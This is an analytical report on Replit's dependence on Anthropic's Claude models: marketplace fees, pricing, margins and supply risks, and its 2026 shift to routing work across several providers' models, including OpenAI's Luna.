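Anthropic's sales through cloud marketplaces such as Google's and Amazon's came to $2.16 billion in 2025, according to figures from its stock-market listing prospectus reported in QbitAI's *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026). That was 47% of Anthropic's revenue, up from 11% in 2023. The cloud companies kept about $351 million, or roughly 16%. At that average rate, if Replit spent $100 on Claude through Google, Google would keep $16 and Anthropic would get $84. Anthropic would count the full $100 as revenue and Google's share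 as a marketing cost, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Replit's terms are not public.

Google also invests in Anthropic, is one of its main suppliers of computing power, and competes with it through its Gemini models. 程 points out that the cloud companies can see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms, and could influence how much capacity it gets and how hard their salespeople promote Claude. But if they dropped Claude, they would lose their commission and annoy customers who want several models.

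Buying Claude through Google gave Replit some protection in a dispute with Anthropic, although Google can sell Claude only on terms Anthropic accepts. It also made Replit's supply depend on both companies having enough computing capacity. Anthropic has often run short, and in the third quarter of 2026 it spent $5 billion on expensive short-term computing, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*. A contract with either company would not have helped much during a shortage unless it reserved capacity for Replit.

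### Early access and joint launches

Anthropic's customer story says that Replit valued early access to new Claude features because it could plan its own product around them. The story cites computer use as one feature that Replit adopted early.

A preview is useful mainly because Replit has to adapt its prompts and harness to each new model. If that takes three weeks, a company with a preview can finish by the release date, while a competitor that pays the same price per token but has no preview finishes three weeks later. Anthropic benefits too, because customers can try a new model in a working product on the day Anthropic announces it.

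Catasta's description of same-day launches fits some of Replit's releases better than others. Version 2 of the agent came out just after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but version 1 came out 11 weeks after the model it ran on, and version 4 came out in March 2026, the month after Claude Sonnet 4.6. Same-day launches were therefore probably more common for model upgrades within an existing version than for new numbered versions.

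Early access also tied Replit's plans to Anthropic's calendar. If Anthropic delayed a model, Replit might have to delay the features that needed it.

### What Anthropic gained

Part of the gain was advertising. Anthropic's story about Replit includes a user in India who built applications on a phone, earned enough to buy a first laptop and went on to build software for companies. It also says that people in sales, operations and marketing were adopting Replit. Few of them would have bought tokens from Anthropic directly. The story's figures are inconsistent, with more than 100,000 Replit applications on Google's hosting service in one place and "tens of thousands" in another.

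Anthropic also gained revenue, but no figure for Replit's spending on Claude is public. Replit's revenue, which gives a rough upper limit, was only $2.8 million in 2024, according to Platformer's *Replit’s CEO on building a company that can run itself*. Replit therefore cannot have been an important source of income for Anthropic that year unless it spent far more than it earned. By August 2026, Replit said it was on track for an annual run rate of $1 billion by the end of the year.

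If Replit had earned at that rate since January and spent all of it on Claude, it would have paid $750 million over nine months, about 2.3% of the $33.2 billion that Anthropic took in over the same period. Adding the entire $400 million Replit raised from investors in March would bring its share to only about 3.5%. The true share must have been much lower, since Replit also pays for staff, hosting and other companies' models.

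Anthropic made its finances public in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, and amended it on November 2 with results through September. Neither Sacra's summary of the amendment nor 程's article on the prospectus mentions Replit. They do describe dependence on a few large customers:

| Period | Largest customers' share of Anthropic's revenue |
|---|---|
| 2025 | Two unnamed customers, 12% each |
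| January to September 2026 | No customer above 10%; the five largest together about 25% |
| July to September 2026 | The five largest together 21% |

The two customers in 2025 each paid about $550 million. 程 repeats some investors' guess that they were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, coding tools that offer a choice of models.

Many of Anthropic's large customers have no long-term contract and can reduce their spending at any time. At the end of September 2026, Anthropic had $13.8 billion in contracted revenue still to come, less than the $17 billion it had just earned in one quarter. It therefore had good reason to keep its customers happy as a group, but much less reason to make concessions to Replit in particular. Replit's bargaining power probably fell as Anthropic grew, even though Replit's bill was rising.

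### Losing access to a model

A coding company can quickly lose access to the models it relies on. In June 2025, Anthropic gave Windsurf, a code editor that recommended Claude to its users, less than a week's notice before withdrawing almost all of its access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Days earlier, Bloomberg had reported that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf for $3 billion, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025).

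Windsurf said it had always been willing to pay for the capacity and that Anthropic's conduct would harm others in the industry. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, confirmed that the reported takeover was the main reason. He said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", and that Anthropic was short of computing power and preferred to use it for "lasting partnerships".

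The first reason did not apply to Replit, since there were no reports of a competing AI lab buying it. The second could apply to any customer, because a provider that has to ration its models judges which partnerships are likely to last.

Windsurf could still get some Claude capacity from third-party providers, but not enough to meet demand. It stopped offering Claude models directly to free and trial users and cut the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter to make up for the loss. Users who wanted Claude could connect their own API key, which means opening an account with Anthropic and paying it separately. Programmers can tolerate that workaround, but it would have worked badly for Replit, because customers like the hair salon owner do not know what an API key is and pay Replit to handle such details.

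Replit was also less prepared to switch models than Windsurf was. In June 2025, its agent ran mainly on Claude Sonnet 4, with one set of prompts and no model menu. A similar cut would have forced Replit to adapt the whole agent to another model within days or rely on whatever Google could supply.

In November 2026, OpenAI also decided to stop supplying models to a coding company, Cursor, so Replit could not have removed the risk of being cut off by replacing Anthropic with OpenAI. Cursor had a partial alternative in Composer 2.5, which it had built on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. Moonshot publishes the parameters of its Kimi models, so other companies can run them on their own machines. Moonshot can decline to publish its next model, but it can't easily take back one that others have already downloaded.

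A provider may also have to withdraw a model against its will. The Information's *Anthropic Blindsides Its Business Partners* reports that on June 12, 2026, Anthropic suspended customers' access to its latest models after a government order, three days after their public release. A company that had launched a product on those models that week would have needed a fallback immediately. Early access makes this problem worse, because the customers who adopt a model first have the most to undo. Older Claude models would have been the easiest fallback for Replit, since its prompts already suited them.

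### Price changes

Replit pays for models by use, while its customers pay partly through fixed monthly plans, so a change in a provider's prices affects Replit first. The salon owner in the earlier example pays $20 and uses $9 of tokens and $3 of hosting, which leaves Replit $8. If the provider raised its prices by 20%, Replit would pay $1.80 more and lose over a fifth of that $8.

Recent price changes have mostly been cuts rather than increases. Anthropic estimated that price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. So the greater risk for Replit in relying on one provider was that another provider might lower its prices further and Replit would be unable to switch quickly.

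The amount of work each request will take is also uncertain. Masad told Platformer that a prompt to a vibe-coding product might cost $10, $20 or a whole month's credits, and that the user cannot tell in advance. He had trained a small model to estimate the cost and said it was working surprisingly well. A good estimate would let Replit warn the customer before starting, or choose a cheaper model if it had one that could do the job.

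### Competition from Anthropic

Anthropic's own products overlap with Replit's to different degrees. Claude Code, launched in February 2025, edits files, runs commands and tests the result, much as Replit Agent does. But it began as a tool for programmers and works through a terminal, a code editor or a cloud session, so someone who doesn't program, such as a salon owner, is not its most likely customer.

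Claude Design, which makes prototypes and page layouts from a description, comes closer to Replit's market. Casey Newton, who interviewed Masad for Platformer and calls himself non-technical, used it to redesign the Platformer website in his browser in ten minutes. Masad answered that Replit Design suggests variations to people who don't have the vocabulary to ask for them, and also offers models from other companies.

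Claude Managed Agents competes with a different part of Replit. It rents out the harness, meaning the place where an agent runs, the loop that calls the model, and the record of the agent's work. Anthropic charges for tokens plus $0.08 for each hour that a session is active, so a six-hour run would add $0.48 to the token bill. The service, still in beta, could save a new competitor some of the engineering that Replit had to do itself in 2024, though it does not provide a finished product such as a salon's booking site.

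Masad says that Replit Agent "invented the coding agent" and that Claude Code and others copied it. Replit Agent came out five months before Claude Code, which is consistent with his claim but does not show copying. Other companies had already tried to build coding agents on earlier models, and once models could edit several files reliably, more than one company was likely to turn that ability into a product.

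The Information reported on June 11, 2026 that Anthropic's business partners and customers feared its power and its launch of apps that competed with theirs. The next day, PYMNTS's *Anthropic Vertical Software Rollout Threatens Enterprise AI Builders* (2026) described Anthropic's industry-specific tools as a threat to companies that build such tools on its models.

The worry has a sound economic basis. As a hypothetical example, suppose a job uses tokens that Anthropic sells for $8 and can supply for $4. Replit has to charge more than $8 to make a profit, while Anthropic could sell the finished job for $7 and still earn $3 before its other costs. A provider has this advantage whenever it sells its models for more than they cost to run.

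Anthropic also has reasons to hold back. Usage charges made up 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and subscriptions made up the other 21%. Some of the paid usage came through Anthropic's own products, but a large part came from companies that build on Claude and could leave. Sacra cites a November 2026 Forbes report that Spellbook, which makes contract review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market with Claude for Legal.

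Kaplan, commenting on Windsurf, saw no future in supplying a direct competitor. But Windsurf had bought Claude for months while competing with Claude Code, and Anthropic acted only when OpenAI seemed about to acquire the company. This suggests that Replit could compete with Anthropic's applications and remain a customer. Masad attributed the break in October 2026 to cost, the quality of the partnership and model performance.

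### Masad's case for using several models

Earlier that month, in *Beyond the God Model*, an episode of the investment firm a16z's podcast, Masad and Alex Atallah of OpenRouter discussed whether the future of AI would look more like an ecosystem of specialized models than one all-purpose model. If it does, a company that relies on a single lab will get worse results on some tasks, even if the lab never cuts it off or raises its prices.

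As an example, Masad had told Platformer in August that Moonshot's Kimi had become better at design than Claude because it reasoned about the design first, while Claude went straight to writing code. This was his own judgment of one kind of work, and he offered no test results.

Both podcast guests had a commercial interest in the argument. OpenRouter sells access to many companies' models through one API, and Replit was by then promoting its choice of models as an advantage over Claude Design. Using models from several labs means adapting and testing the agent for each lab's models. That would have been a heavy burden for Replit in early 2025, when it had about 65 people. With far more revenue and $400 million of new investment, Replit could afford it more easily in 2026.

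## How much did model prices matter to Replit?

At times in 2025, Replit spent more on serving its customers than they paid, mainly because of the price of AI models. Cost was one of the reasons Masad gave in October 2026 for no longer working with Anthropic. By then OpenAI had cut its prices more sharply than Anthropic, but how much Replit could save depended on which models it compared and how well its harness used them.

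### Why agents run up large bills

Most of the tokens in a build are input because each call resends the earlier steps. Factory's *Droid 1.0* (2026), which describes a harness other than Replit's, reports that agents now work for hours or days over hundreds of turns. Tunguz (2026), a venture investor, reports that input makes up 86% to 98% of the tokens that pass through OpenRouter. Output tokens usually cost about five times as much as input tokens, but at those shares input would still account for 55% to 91% of the bill before any discount.

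The main discount is caching, in which the provider stores its processed version of a text and reuses it when a later call begins with the same text. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, storing text for five minutes costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and on most models each later use costs 0.1 times the normal price. Over ten calls, a cached passage therefore costs 1.25 + 9 × 0.1 = 2.15 times the normal price of sending it once, instead of ten times.

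The discount applies only while the beginning of the text stays the same. When Replit condenses a conversation to fit the context window, the model has to process the new summary and everything after it again. The cache also expires if the salon owner spends ten minutes looking at the booking page before asking for a change, unless Replit has paid twice the input price to keep it for an hour.

In practice, harnesses get only part of the saving from caching. Runta's *FrontierHarness Eval* compared 12 harness configurations running Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 on the same programming tasks. In successful runs, the median share of input that came from the cache ranged from 68% to 88%.

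Replit also saved money by giving minor steps to small models. In the forum thread *I wish we could hook up our own API to the assistant*, someone writing for Replit said that running the whole agent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet would cost far more.

Anthropic charged the same price for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Sonnet 4, at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Over the same period, Replit Agent went from working for a few minutes at a time to working for up to 200 minutes. *Why Replit is Betting AI Prices Will Never Come Down* (Holmes, The Information) describes pressure on Replit and Cursor because the best models had barely become cheaper in a year, while applications needed more processing to get better results.

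### What would one build cost?

Suppose Replit Agent builds the salon's website in 100 calls to one model. The first call contains 20,000 tokens, each later call contains 1,000 more than the last, and the model writes 600 tokens per call. In total, Replit sends 6.95 million tokens and receives 60,000. Suppose also that 80% of the input comes from the cache and that Replit pays the higher cache-storage price for the rest. These figures are assumptions, since Replit does not publish its own.

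The prices below are those Anthropic and OpenAI listed publicly in October 2026. The GPT-5.6 Luna prices come from *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum. The table is based on the assumption that OpenAI's usual 25% surcharge for storing text also applied to Luna.

| Model | Input / output, per million tokens | Cached input, per million tokens | Build without caching | Build with caching |
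|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $10 / $50 | $0.25 | $72.50 | $21.77 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $1.00 | $72.50 | $25.94 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $5 / $25 | $0.50 | $36.25 | $12.97 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $0.20 | $29.00 | $9.26 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $4 / $20 | $0.40 | $29.00 | $10.37 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 / $10 | $0.10 | $14.50 | $4.63 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 / $1.20 | $0.02 | $1.46 | $0.53 |

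In the summer of 2026, Replit offered Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, and Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1. The other rows list newer models that Replit could have adopted by October.

With Opus 5, the cached input costs $2.78, the output $1.50, and the fifth of the input that missed the cache $8.69, which is most of the total. If Replit's harness had cached every repeated token, the same build would cost $5.66. Better caching could therefore save Replit more than switching from Opus 5 to GPT-5.6 Sol.

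In the table, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 costs less than GPT-5.6 Sol because its cached input is half the price, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 costs less than Astra for a similar reason. But GPT-6.1 Sol costs exactly half as much as Opus 5.5 in every category, so the same number of tokens costs half as much unless any request is very long.

That gap was recent. Until August 21, GPT-5.6 Sol cost $5 for input, the same as Opus 5, and $30 for output, which was more than Opus 5. OpenAI then cut the price, and on September 22 it released GPT-6 Sol at $2 and $10, half of GPT-5.6 Sol's reduced price, according to Yotta Labs (2026). In about a month, OpenAI had lowered the Sol line's input price by 60% and its output price by two-thirds. Anthropic cut its prices by 20% between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, with a larger cut for cached input.

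GPT-6.1 Sol's price advantage over Opus 5.5 shrinks in very long conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says that input and cache prices double once a request exceeds 272,000 tokens, while Anthropic charges the same rate up to a million tokens. At OpenAI's long-context rate, GPT-6.1 Sol costs the same as Opus 5.5 for input and cached input, and is cheaper only for output. This probably mattered little to Replit, because most of its tasks fit within 200,000 tokens.

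The amount of text in a token varies between models. A tokenizer is the program that divides text into tokens, and Anthropic introduced a new one with Opus 4.7. If one model's tokenizer divides the salon's code into 20% more tokens than another's, processing that code costs 20% more at the same price per token. Models also differ in how much they reason before they act, and providers charge for that reasoning as output. Replit lets users raise or lower the amount of reasoning for each model.

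Cheaper tokens do not necessarily make an application cheaper to build. Suppose one model costs $9.26 per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time, while another costs $4.63 and succeeds 40% of the time. If every failure means starting again, a finished application costs an average of $10.29 with the first model and $11.58 with the second. Jain's test with the added layer of checks suggests that a good harness can change success rates considerably.

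The harness also changes the cost of an attempt. Runta's *Introducing FrontierHarness Eval v1.1*, from November 2026, reports 27,280 runs of 22 harnesses with five models. With the same model, the most expensive harness cost between 1.8 and 5 times as much per task as the cheapest, a difference about as large as that between Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, or larger. The best-value harness also differed for each model, so Replit could not assume that software it had tuned for Claude would be as economical with OpenAI's models.

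### From $25 a month to charging by effort

When Replit released the agent in September 2024, users needed the Core subscription, which cost $25 a month. A flat fee is risky when costs rise with use, because a few heavy users can push total costs above revenue. Suppose 100 customers pay $25 each. If 90 of them use $5 of tokens each and the other ten use $250 each, Replit collects $2,500 and spends $2,950.

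Meyer argues in *Replit's Existential Problem* that no flat fee could solve this, because a fee that covered the average user's consumption plus a margin would be too expensive for a newcomer. He also thinks inexperienced users are especially costly because they ask more of the AI.

Replit added charges for agent use in late 2024, according to Sacra. It charged $0.25 for each checkpoint the agent saved, so a small edit cost $0.25 and a large task could cost several times that.

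The price of a checkpoint was still only loosely related to Replit's costs. At Sonnet's prices, a call with 50,000 tokens of input, 80% of them cached, and 600 tokens of output cost about 6 cents, so a checkpoint covered about four such calls. Replit lost money on a checkpoint if the agent needed ten calls to find a mistake, and the user overpaid if the agent changed the color of a button in one call.

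In June 2025, Replit replaced the fixed price with one based on the agent's effort. Replit told users by email, which zahirbmirza (2025) posted in *Replit just changed their Pricing*, that small changes would typically cost less than $0.25. The agent would combine larger tasks into a single checkpoint, which might cost more. Plushcap's *Effort-Based Pricing Recap* puts the cheapest requests at $0.06.

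New users got the new pricing on June 18, and Replit began moving existing users to it on July 2. On July 11, Replit miscalculated the charges of about 6% of paying users, and it compensated them with refunds and credits. In its *Effort-Based Pricing Recap*, Replit defended the new system but admitted that the transition "did not meet our standards".

Many complaints were about unpredictable bills. Pangan, in *Replit pricing explained*, says the 2025 change left many people with surprise bills, sometimes for hundreds of dollars in one day. Pangan writes for a company that sells AI software and doesn't count these bills, so they may have been rare. Even so, users cannot tell in advance what a prompt will cost, as Masad told Platformer. They may also pay for the agent to fix its own mistakes.

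Charging by effort moved much of the risk from Replit to its users. The change came shortly before version 3 of the agent, which could run for 200 minutes. Under the old system, a run that long could have cost Replit far more than the user paid for its checkpoints.

Replit changed its plans again in early 2026. In *People really don't like metered billing*, Ayush (2026) saw the change as a response to the wider problem that customers find their bills harder to predict as agents run for longer. Ayush co-founded Autumn, a billing-software company, and so has a commercial interest in the subject.

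Replit says its later Core and Pro plans, at $20 and $100 a month, include monthly credits, and that Pro users can carry unused credits forward for two months. Outside Free Mode, requests still use credits based on the effort involved, even if the agent only makes a plan. Replit asks for confirmation before paid work starts and lets users set a spending limit. In Free Mode, Replit again pays for the tokens itself, up to an allowance, which it can afford only with a very cheap model.

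### Revenue and gross margin

Replit's revenue grew quickly after it released the agent. The figures come from Masad and from Muppidi (2025), in The Information's *Replit’s Margins Illustrate the High Costs of Coding Agents*. Masad gave the June 2025 figure in a post, which Dataconomy reported, and the 2024 and 2026 figures in an interview, which TechCrunch covered in *Replit’s Amjad Masad on the Cursor deal, fighting Apple*.

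| Period | Revenue | Source |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | $2 million, annualized | The Information |
| All of 2024 | $2.8 million | Masad, on April 30, 2026 |
| February 2025 | More than $32 million, annualized | The Information |
| June 2025 | $100 million in annual recurring revenue, up from $10 million six months earlier | Masad |
| July 2025 | $144 million, annualized | A person close to Replit, to The Information |
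| April 2026 | Heading for an annual run rate of $1 billion | Masad |

The early revenue figures are consistent with each other. At $2 million a year, Replit would have earned about $1.3 million from January to August 2024. The remaining $1.5 million for the year implies an average annual rate of about $4.4 million from September to December, which is between the annual rates of $2 million in August and $10 million at the end of the year.

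The $1 billion figure is harder to interpret, partly because Masad said only that Replit was heading toward that annual run rate. A run rate also projects current spending over a full year, and a shop owner who spends $200 on a website in May may spend nothing in June.

Muppidi reports that Replit's gross margin ranged from −14% to 36% in 2025, and attributes the low margins to the cost of the models behind the agent. Replit spent $114 on direct costs for every $100 of revenue at the lowest margin, compared with $64 at the highest. On July's revenue of about $12 million, that difference would be about $6 million.

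In the April 2026 interview, Masad said that Replit had been "gross margin positive" for more than a year. Both his account and Muppidi's can be right if the negative margins came before the end of April 2025. Version 2 of the agent came out in February 2025 and worked for much longer than version 1, while Replit still charged by the checkpoint. This would explain a loss in the spring, though Muppidi does not say which months had negative margins.

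*Why Replit's $9B Valuation Looks Cheap*, by Lago, another billing-software company, supports that explanation secondhand. According to Lago, Masad acknowledged that version 2's pricing had left Replit "out of whack" because of what Anthropic charged for running its models. Lago puts Replit's overall margin at about 23% in mid-2025 and cites Masad's claim that enterprise accounts had margins above 80%. If both figures are right, individual subscribers were much less profitable than large companies, and Replit had the most to gain from cheaper models on the Core plan.

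A positive gross margin can still be very small, and it excludes salaries and most other costs. Masad cited a positive gross margin as a reason Replit could stay independent. He contrasted Replit with Cursor, whose gross margin was reportedly −23%, according to the newsletter The AI Colony.

### How far does cost explain leaving Claude?

Cost is a credible reason for Replit to use less Claude. In a hypothetical month, Replit earns $80 million and spends $32 million of it on Claude. Moving half of its Claude work to an equally good model at half the price would save $8 million, or ten percentage points of gross margin.

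But Replit could get those savings without dropping Claude altogether, by sending routine requests to Luna and keeping Claude for work on which it was better. In April 2026, according to The AI Colony, Masad ranked Anthropic best for the agent's main loop and for using tools, and Google's Flash models best for price and performance. OpenAI's later price cuts strengthened the case for moving work away from Claude, but only for tasks that OpenAI's models could finish about as reliably.

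Effort-based pricing also weakened the link between Claude's price and Replit's margin. When a user chooses an expensive model, Replit can pass on some or all of the cost. A high price may then hurt Replit mainly by discouraging use. This was a real concern, because Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported in July that AI customers had become much more interested in price.

Public prices don't show how much Replit would have saved, because its contracts with Anthropic and OpenAI are not public. Anthropic negotiates volume discounts case by case. A 50% discount would have lowered the price of Opus 5.5 to the public price of GPT-6.1 Sol for the same number of tokens, but OpenAI could have offered Replit a discount too.

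## How did Replit come to use several companies' models in 2026?

In April 2026, customers who chose Power, then the highest mode of Replit Agent, got one model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. By late September they could pick from several companies' models or let Replit choose, and new sessions on the Core and Pro plans started on an OpenAI model.

### From one Claude model to a menu

In June, Replit was still quick to adopt Anthropic's newest models. *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9. Replit offered it the same day in its High Effort setting. High Effort was already a simple kind of model routing, since the agent used the expensive model only for requests it judged hard.

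The government order of June 12 soon took Fable 5, the model behind Replit's newest setting, offline for 19 days. According to Valletta Software's *Claude Fable 5 Is Back* (2026), it returned on July 1 with a new safety filter for the technique that had triggered the order. Harvey's *Fable 5 Is Back, and Developers Are Stress-Testing It* (2026) reports that access was limited at first and that developers' reactions were mixed. The outage probably did little harm, because most of the agent's work did not depend on Fable 5.

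At the end of July, Replit began letting users choose the agent's primary model from a menu. The table shows the models that Replit listed before it introduced Free Mode, excluding faster versions of the same models. Replit renamed the two higher modes in August, so "Power" refers to the top mode before August 19 and the middle mode after that date.

| Mode in July | Name from August 19 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Chinese labs |
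|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | Free Mode, for users on the Starter plan | None | GPT-5.6 Luna | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Kimi K2.7, DeepSeek V4 Flash |
| Economy | Power | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Terra | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GLM 5.2 |
| Power | Max | Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Kimi K3 |

Three of the five models in the highest mode were still Claude models, but Claude had none in Lite, where Replit needed the lowest prices. The menu had an "Auto" option only in Economy. If a customer never opened the menu, the agent chose the model it rated best for the request, so Claude was no longer guaranteed a place in the agent even before the August launch with OpenAI.

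### Free Mode and the price of Luna

OpenAI cut the price of Luna by 80% on July 30. Catasta told Forlini that the cut had made Free Mode possible, and Masad said the same in OpenAI's *Replit expands access to software creation with GPT‑5.6 Luna* (2026). Thibault Sottiaux, OpenAI's head of core products and platform, attributed the cut to running the model more efficiently rather than to a new supply of computing power. A price cut that comes from efficiency is more likely to last than one meant to fill idle machines, which matters to a company whose subscription depends on the lower price.

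The salon website in the earlier example costs about $0.53 to build with Luna at the reduced price. Before the cut, when the price was five times as high, it would have cost about $2.65. If Replit spent a whole $20 Core subscription on tokens, the cut would raise the number of such builds it could pay for from seven to 37.

Replit said Core subscribers could create "up to 30 times more" with Free Mode, according to Plushcap's *Replit Introduces Free Mode to Expand What is Possible with AI*. The comparison is presumably with spending the plan's monthly credits on stronger models. In the salon example, Claude Opus 5 costs about 24 times as much as Luna, so the figure is plausible as an upper limit. Replit limits Free Mode use on Core and Pro with an allowance that resets every five hours and a weekly cap. Users who reach a limit have to wait or switch to a paid mode.

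OpenAI and Replit describe the purpose of Free Mode a little differently. OpenAI emphasizes questions, planning and feedback before the user starts building. Replit's help page *Free agent mode* says that users can also create and revise complete applications and make routine changes to existing projects, although video generation and scheduled tasks require a paid mode. Luna was doing the same job Claude had done since 2024 if customers built whole applications in Free Mode, but it took over little of that work if they mainly talked through ideas.

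### How a task moves to a stronger model and back

Suppose the salon owner asks for new opening hours on the website. Luna makes the change at no extra charge. Then the owner opens a second salon and wants customers to choose a location when they book. If the agent judges that a paid mode would handle this better, it recommends one, and the owner can approve it for that request or tell the agent to continue in Free Mode. After the request, the agent returns to Free Mode.

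Catasta described this to Forlini as automatic rerouting, which leaves out the owner's decision about whether to pay. That decision may be difficult for an owner who does not program, because they have to make it without knowing what Luna would get wrong.

OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol can take over from Luna and that the project's context carries over in both directions. Replit's help page mentions only a paid mode. Claude was available in both paid modes, so an escalation from Luna could send work to Anthropic.

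Switching models during a conversation adds a cost because one model cannot use another's cache. Claude Opus 5 would read a 100,000-token conversation for about $0.05 if it was already in Anthropic's cache. After a switch from Luna, Opus 5 would have to process and store the conversation from scratch, which would cost about $0.63. Switching back would cost about $0.025, even if Luna had to store the whole conversation again. An agent that switches to Opus 5 for one long task therefore loses little, but one that switches every few messages could lose much of what it saves by using Luna.

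Replit and OpenAI told Forlini that they would work together on several products after Free Mode, and Catasta said they were working "more and more closely". In its announcement, OpenAI calls the relationship a partnership and quotes its chief executive, Sam Altman. It also says that Replit was an early user of GPT-3, so OpenAI could present the launch as a return to an old customer. Neither announcement mentions an exclusive arrangement, and Forlini notes that developers could reach many models through Replit. Still, joint launches and public praise from the provider's chief executive were the sort of benefit Replit had earlier received from Anthropic.

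### Model routing for everyone

On August 26, a week after Free Mode, Replit made model routing available to all users. The router chooses a model based on what the user wants and how complex the work is, and it can change models as the task changes. Replit's release note *August 28, 2026* (2026) adds that the router selects the effort level, meaning how much the model reasons before it responds. A router can therefore save money without changing providers, for instance by lowering Claude's effort level for a simple edit.

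Replit says it bases the choices on its own tests of how models perform on real tasks. It does not explain how the router weighs quality against speed and cost, which matters a great deal when prices differ so much. If a router always tried Luna first and called Opus 5 only after a failure, the average cost in the salon example would be $0.53 plus $12.97 times Luna's failure rate. That is less than using Opus 5 from the start whenever Luna succeeds more than about 4% of the time, so on cost alone, a router should try Luna first on almost every task.

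The calculation assumes that the agent notices every failure. A booking page that loses one appointment in fifty might pass a quick test, and the salon owner would learn of the fault from an angry customer. The more such faults the agent misses, the more often the router should start with a strong model.

Users can override the router to different degrees:

| Customer | What Replit selects by default | What can be changed |
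|---|---|---|
| Starter | A model in Free Mode | Nothing, without upgrading to a paid plan |
| Core and Pro | A model in Free Mode, with paid modes suggested for harder work | Users can decline the paid mode, or choose a model and effort level in Power or Max |
| Enterprise | A mode and a model from the approved set | Builders can turn off Auto and choose an approved model; administrators decide which models are approved |

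Replit's *Free Mode* says that the mode always uses model routing and doesn't let users choose a model. Forlini had reported that the mode used only one model, Luna. Both can be true if "routing" here means the decision to suggest a paid mode.

Replit let enterprise administrators enable all, some or none of a provider's models, and choose differently for each team. Open-source model providers were disabled by default, so the router did not send a company's work to them unless an administrator enabled them. Companies had to keep at least one Anthropic model enabled, so they could not remove Claude entirely.

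### The claim of equal quality at 65% lower cost

Replit said its testing showed that model routing matched the output quality of the previous version of Max Mode at 65% lower cost. Max was the most expensive mode, so this does not mean that a typical customer's bill fell by 65%. Free Mode users already paid nothing, and Replit said the new Power mode cost the same as the old Economy mode.

The announcement does not name the models it compares, give the number of tasks, define quality or report failure rates. "Cost" could mean either what Replit paid model providers or the credits it charged customers.

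Without the models' names, it is hard to tell from the claim how much work Replit moved away from Claude. If the old Max Mode ran entirely on Claude Opus 5, then at the costs in the salon example, Replit could save 65% by sending about 68% of the builds to Luna and leaving the rest with Opus 5. If the old mode ran entirely on Fable 5, which would cost about $25.94 per build at its original prices, Replit could save 65% by moving 31% of the builds to Luna and 69% to Opus 5. The same saving could therefore mean that Anthropic lost most of the builds or less than a third of them.

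Equal quality is also easier to achieve on simple tasks. If most of the test consisted of small edits that any of the models could make, a cheap router would match an expensive model on nearly all of them. The result would be weak evidence of the router's quality on large projects, for which customers are most likely to choose Max.

### One harness for many models

A router is useful only if each model works well inside Replit's harness. In 2025, Catasta thought that maintaining separate prompts for three models was too much work. By September 2026, Replit was running far more than three models and adding new ones every few weeks.

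Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1. *Fable 5.1 sucht Lücken, Astra wird eingehegt* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Anthropic advertised the model as about 25% cheaper to use than Fable 5, and up to 45% cheaper for agents, although only the price of reading cached text had fallen, from $1.00 to $0.25 per million tokens. Replit's savings therefore depended on how much of the input its harness could read from the cache. In the salon example, the build becomes only 16% cheaper with 80% of the input cached, and 26% cheaper with 90% cached. Switching models interrupts the cache, so customers who used one model throughout a task benefited more from the price cut, but Replit's router was designed to switch between models.

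*Free the models: Harness design at the frontier*, a September 29 post by Replit's engineers, includes a table on Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in production. OpenAI had not yet released Astra on September 1, so Replit can have had at most four weeks of ordinary use of either Fable 5.1 or Astra. Replit's September release notes, as copied in Releasebot's *Replit Updates & Release Notes* (2026), announce neither model, so they are an incomplete record of the models Replit was running.

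Some outside evidence suggests that the strongest models adapt easily to an unfamiliar harness. *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (micjm, 2026) discusses a test by Ramp, a financial software company, which ran models on programming tasks both in their own harnesses and in a generic one that offered only a command line. Claude Fable 5.2 solved 73.4% of the tasks in its own harness and 73.0% in the generic one. Claude Opus 5.5 improved from 67.8% to 71.2% in the generic harness, while OpenAI's small GPT-6 Luna fell from 52.4% to 42.6%.

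micjm's explanation is that smarter models need less help. The pattern has exceptions, though. GPT-6.1 Terra and another model, Muse Wonder, had almost the same score on a general index of ability, 42 and 41, but Terra lost 9.8 percentage points in the generic harness and Muse Wonder lost only 0.8. These are also the extreme cases from Ramp's chart, and most of the models were newer than those in Replit's summer menu.

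If the pattern holds for Replit, moving difficult work from one top model to another would be fairly easy. The cheap models, which save Replit the most money, would need more careful fitting. Free Mode's reliance on Luna alone may have helped, because Replit's engineers could adapt that part of the harness to a single small model.

### How much of Claude's role had moved by the end of September?

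No part of Replit's agent relied exclusively on Claude anymore. By default, new Core and Pro sessions started on OpenAI's Luna, and enterprise teams started with a router that could choose among several providers. The highest mode, which had run on Claude Opus 4.7 in April, now offered a choice of models.

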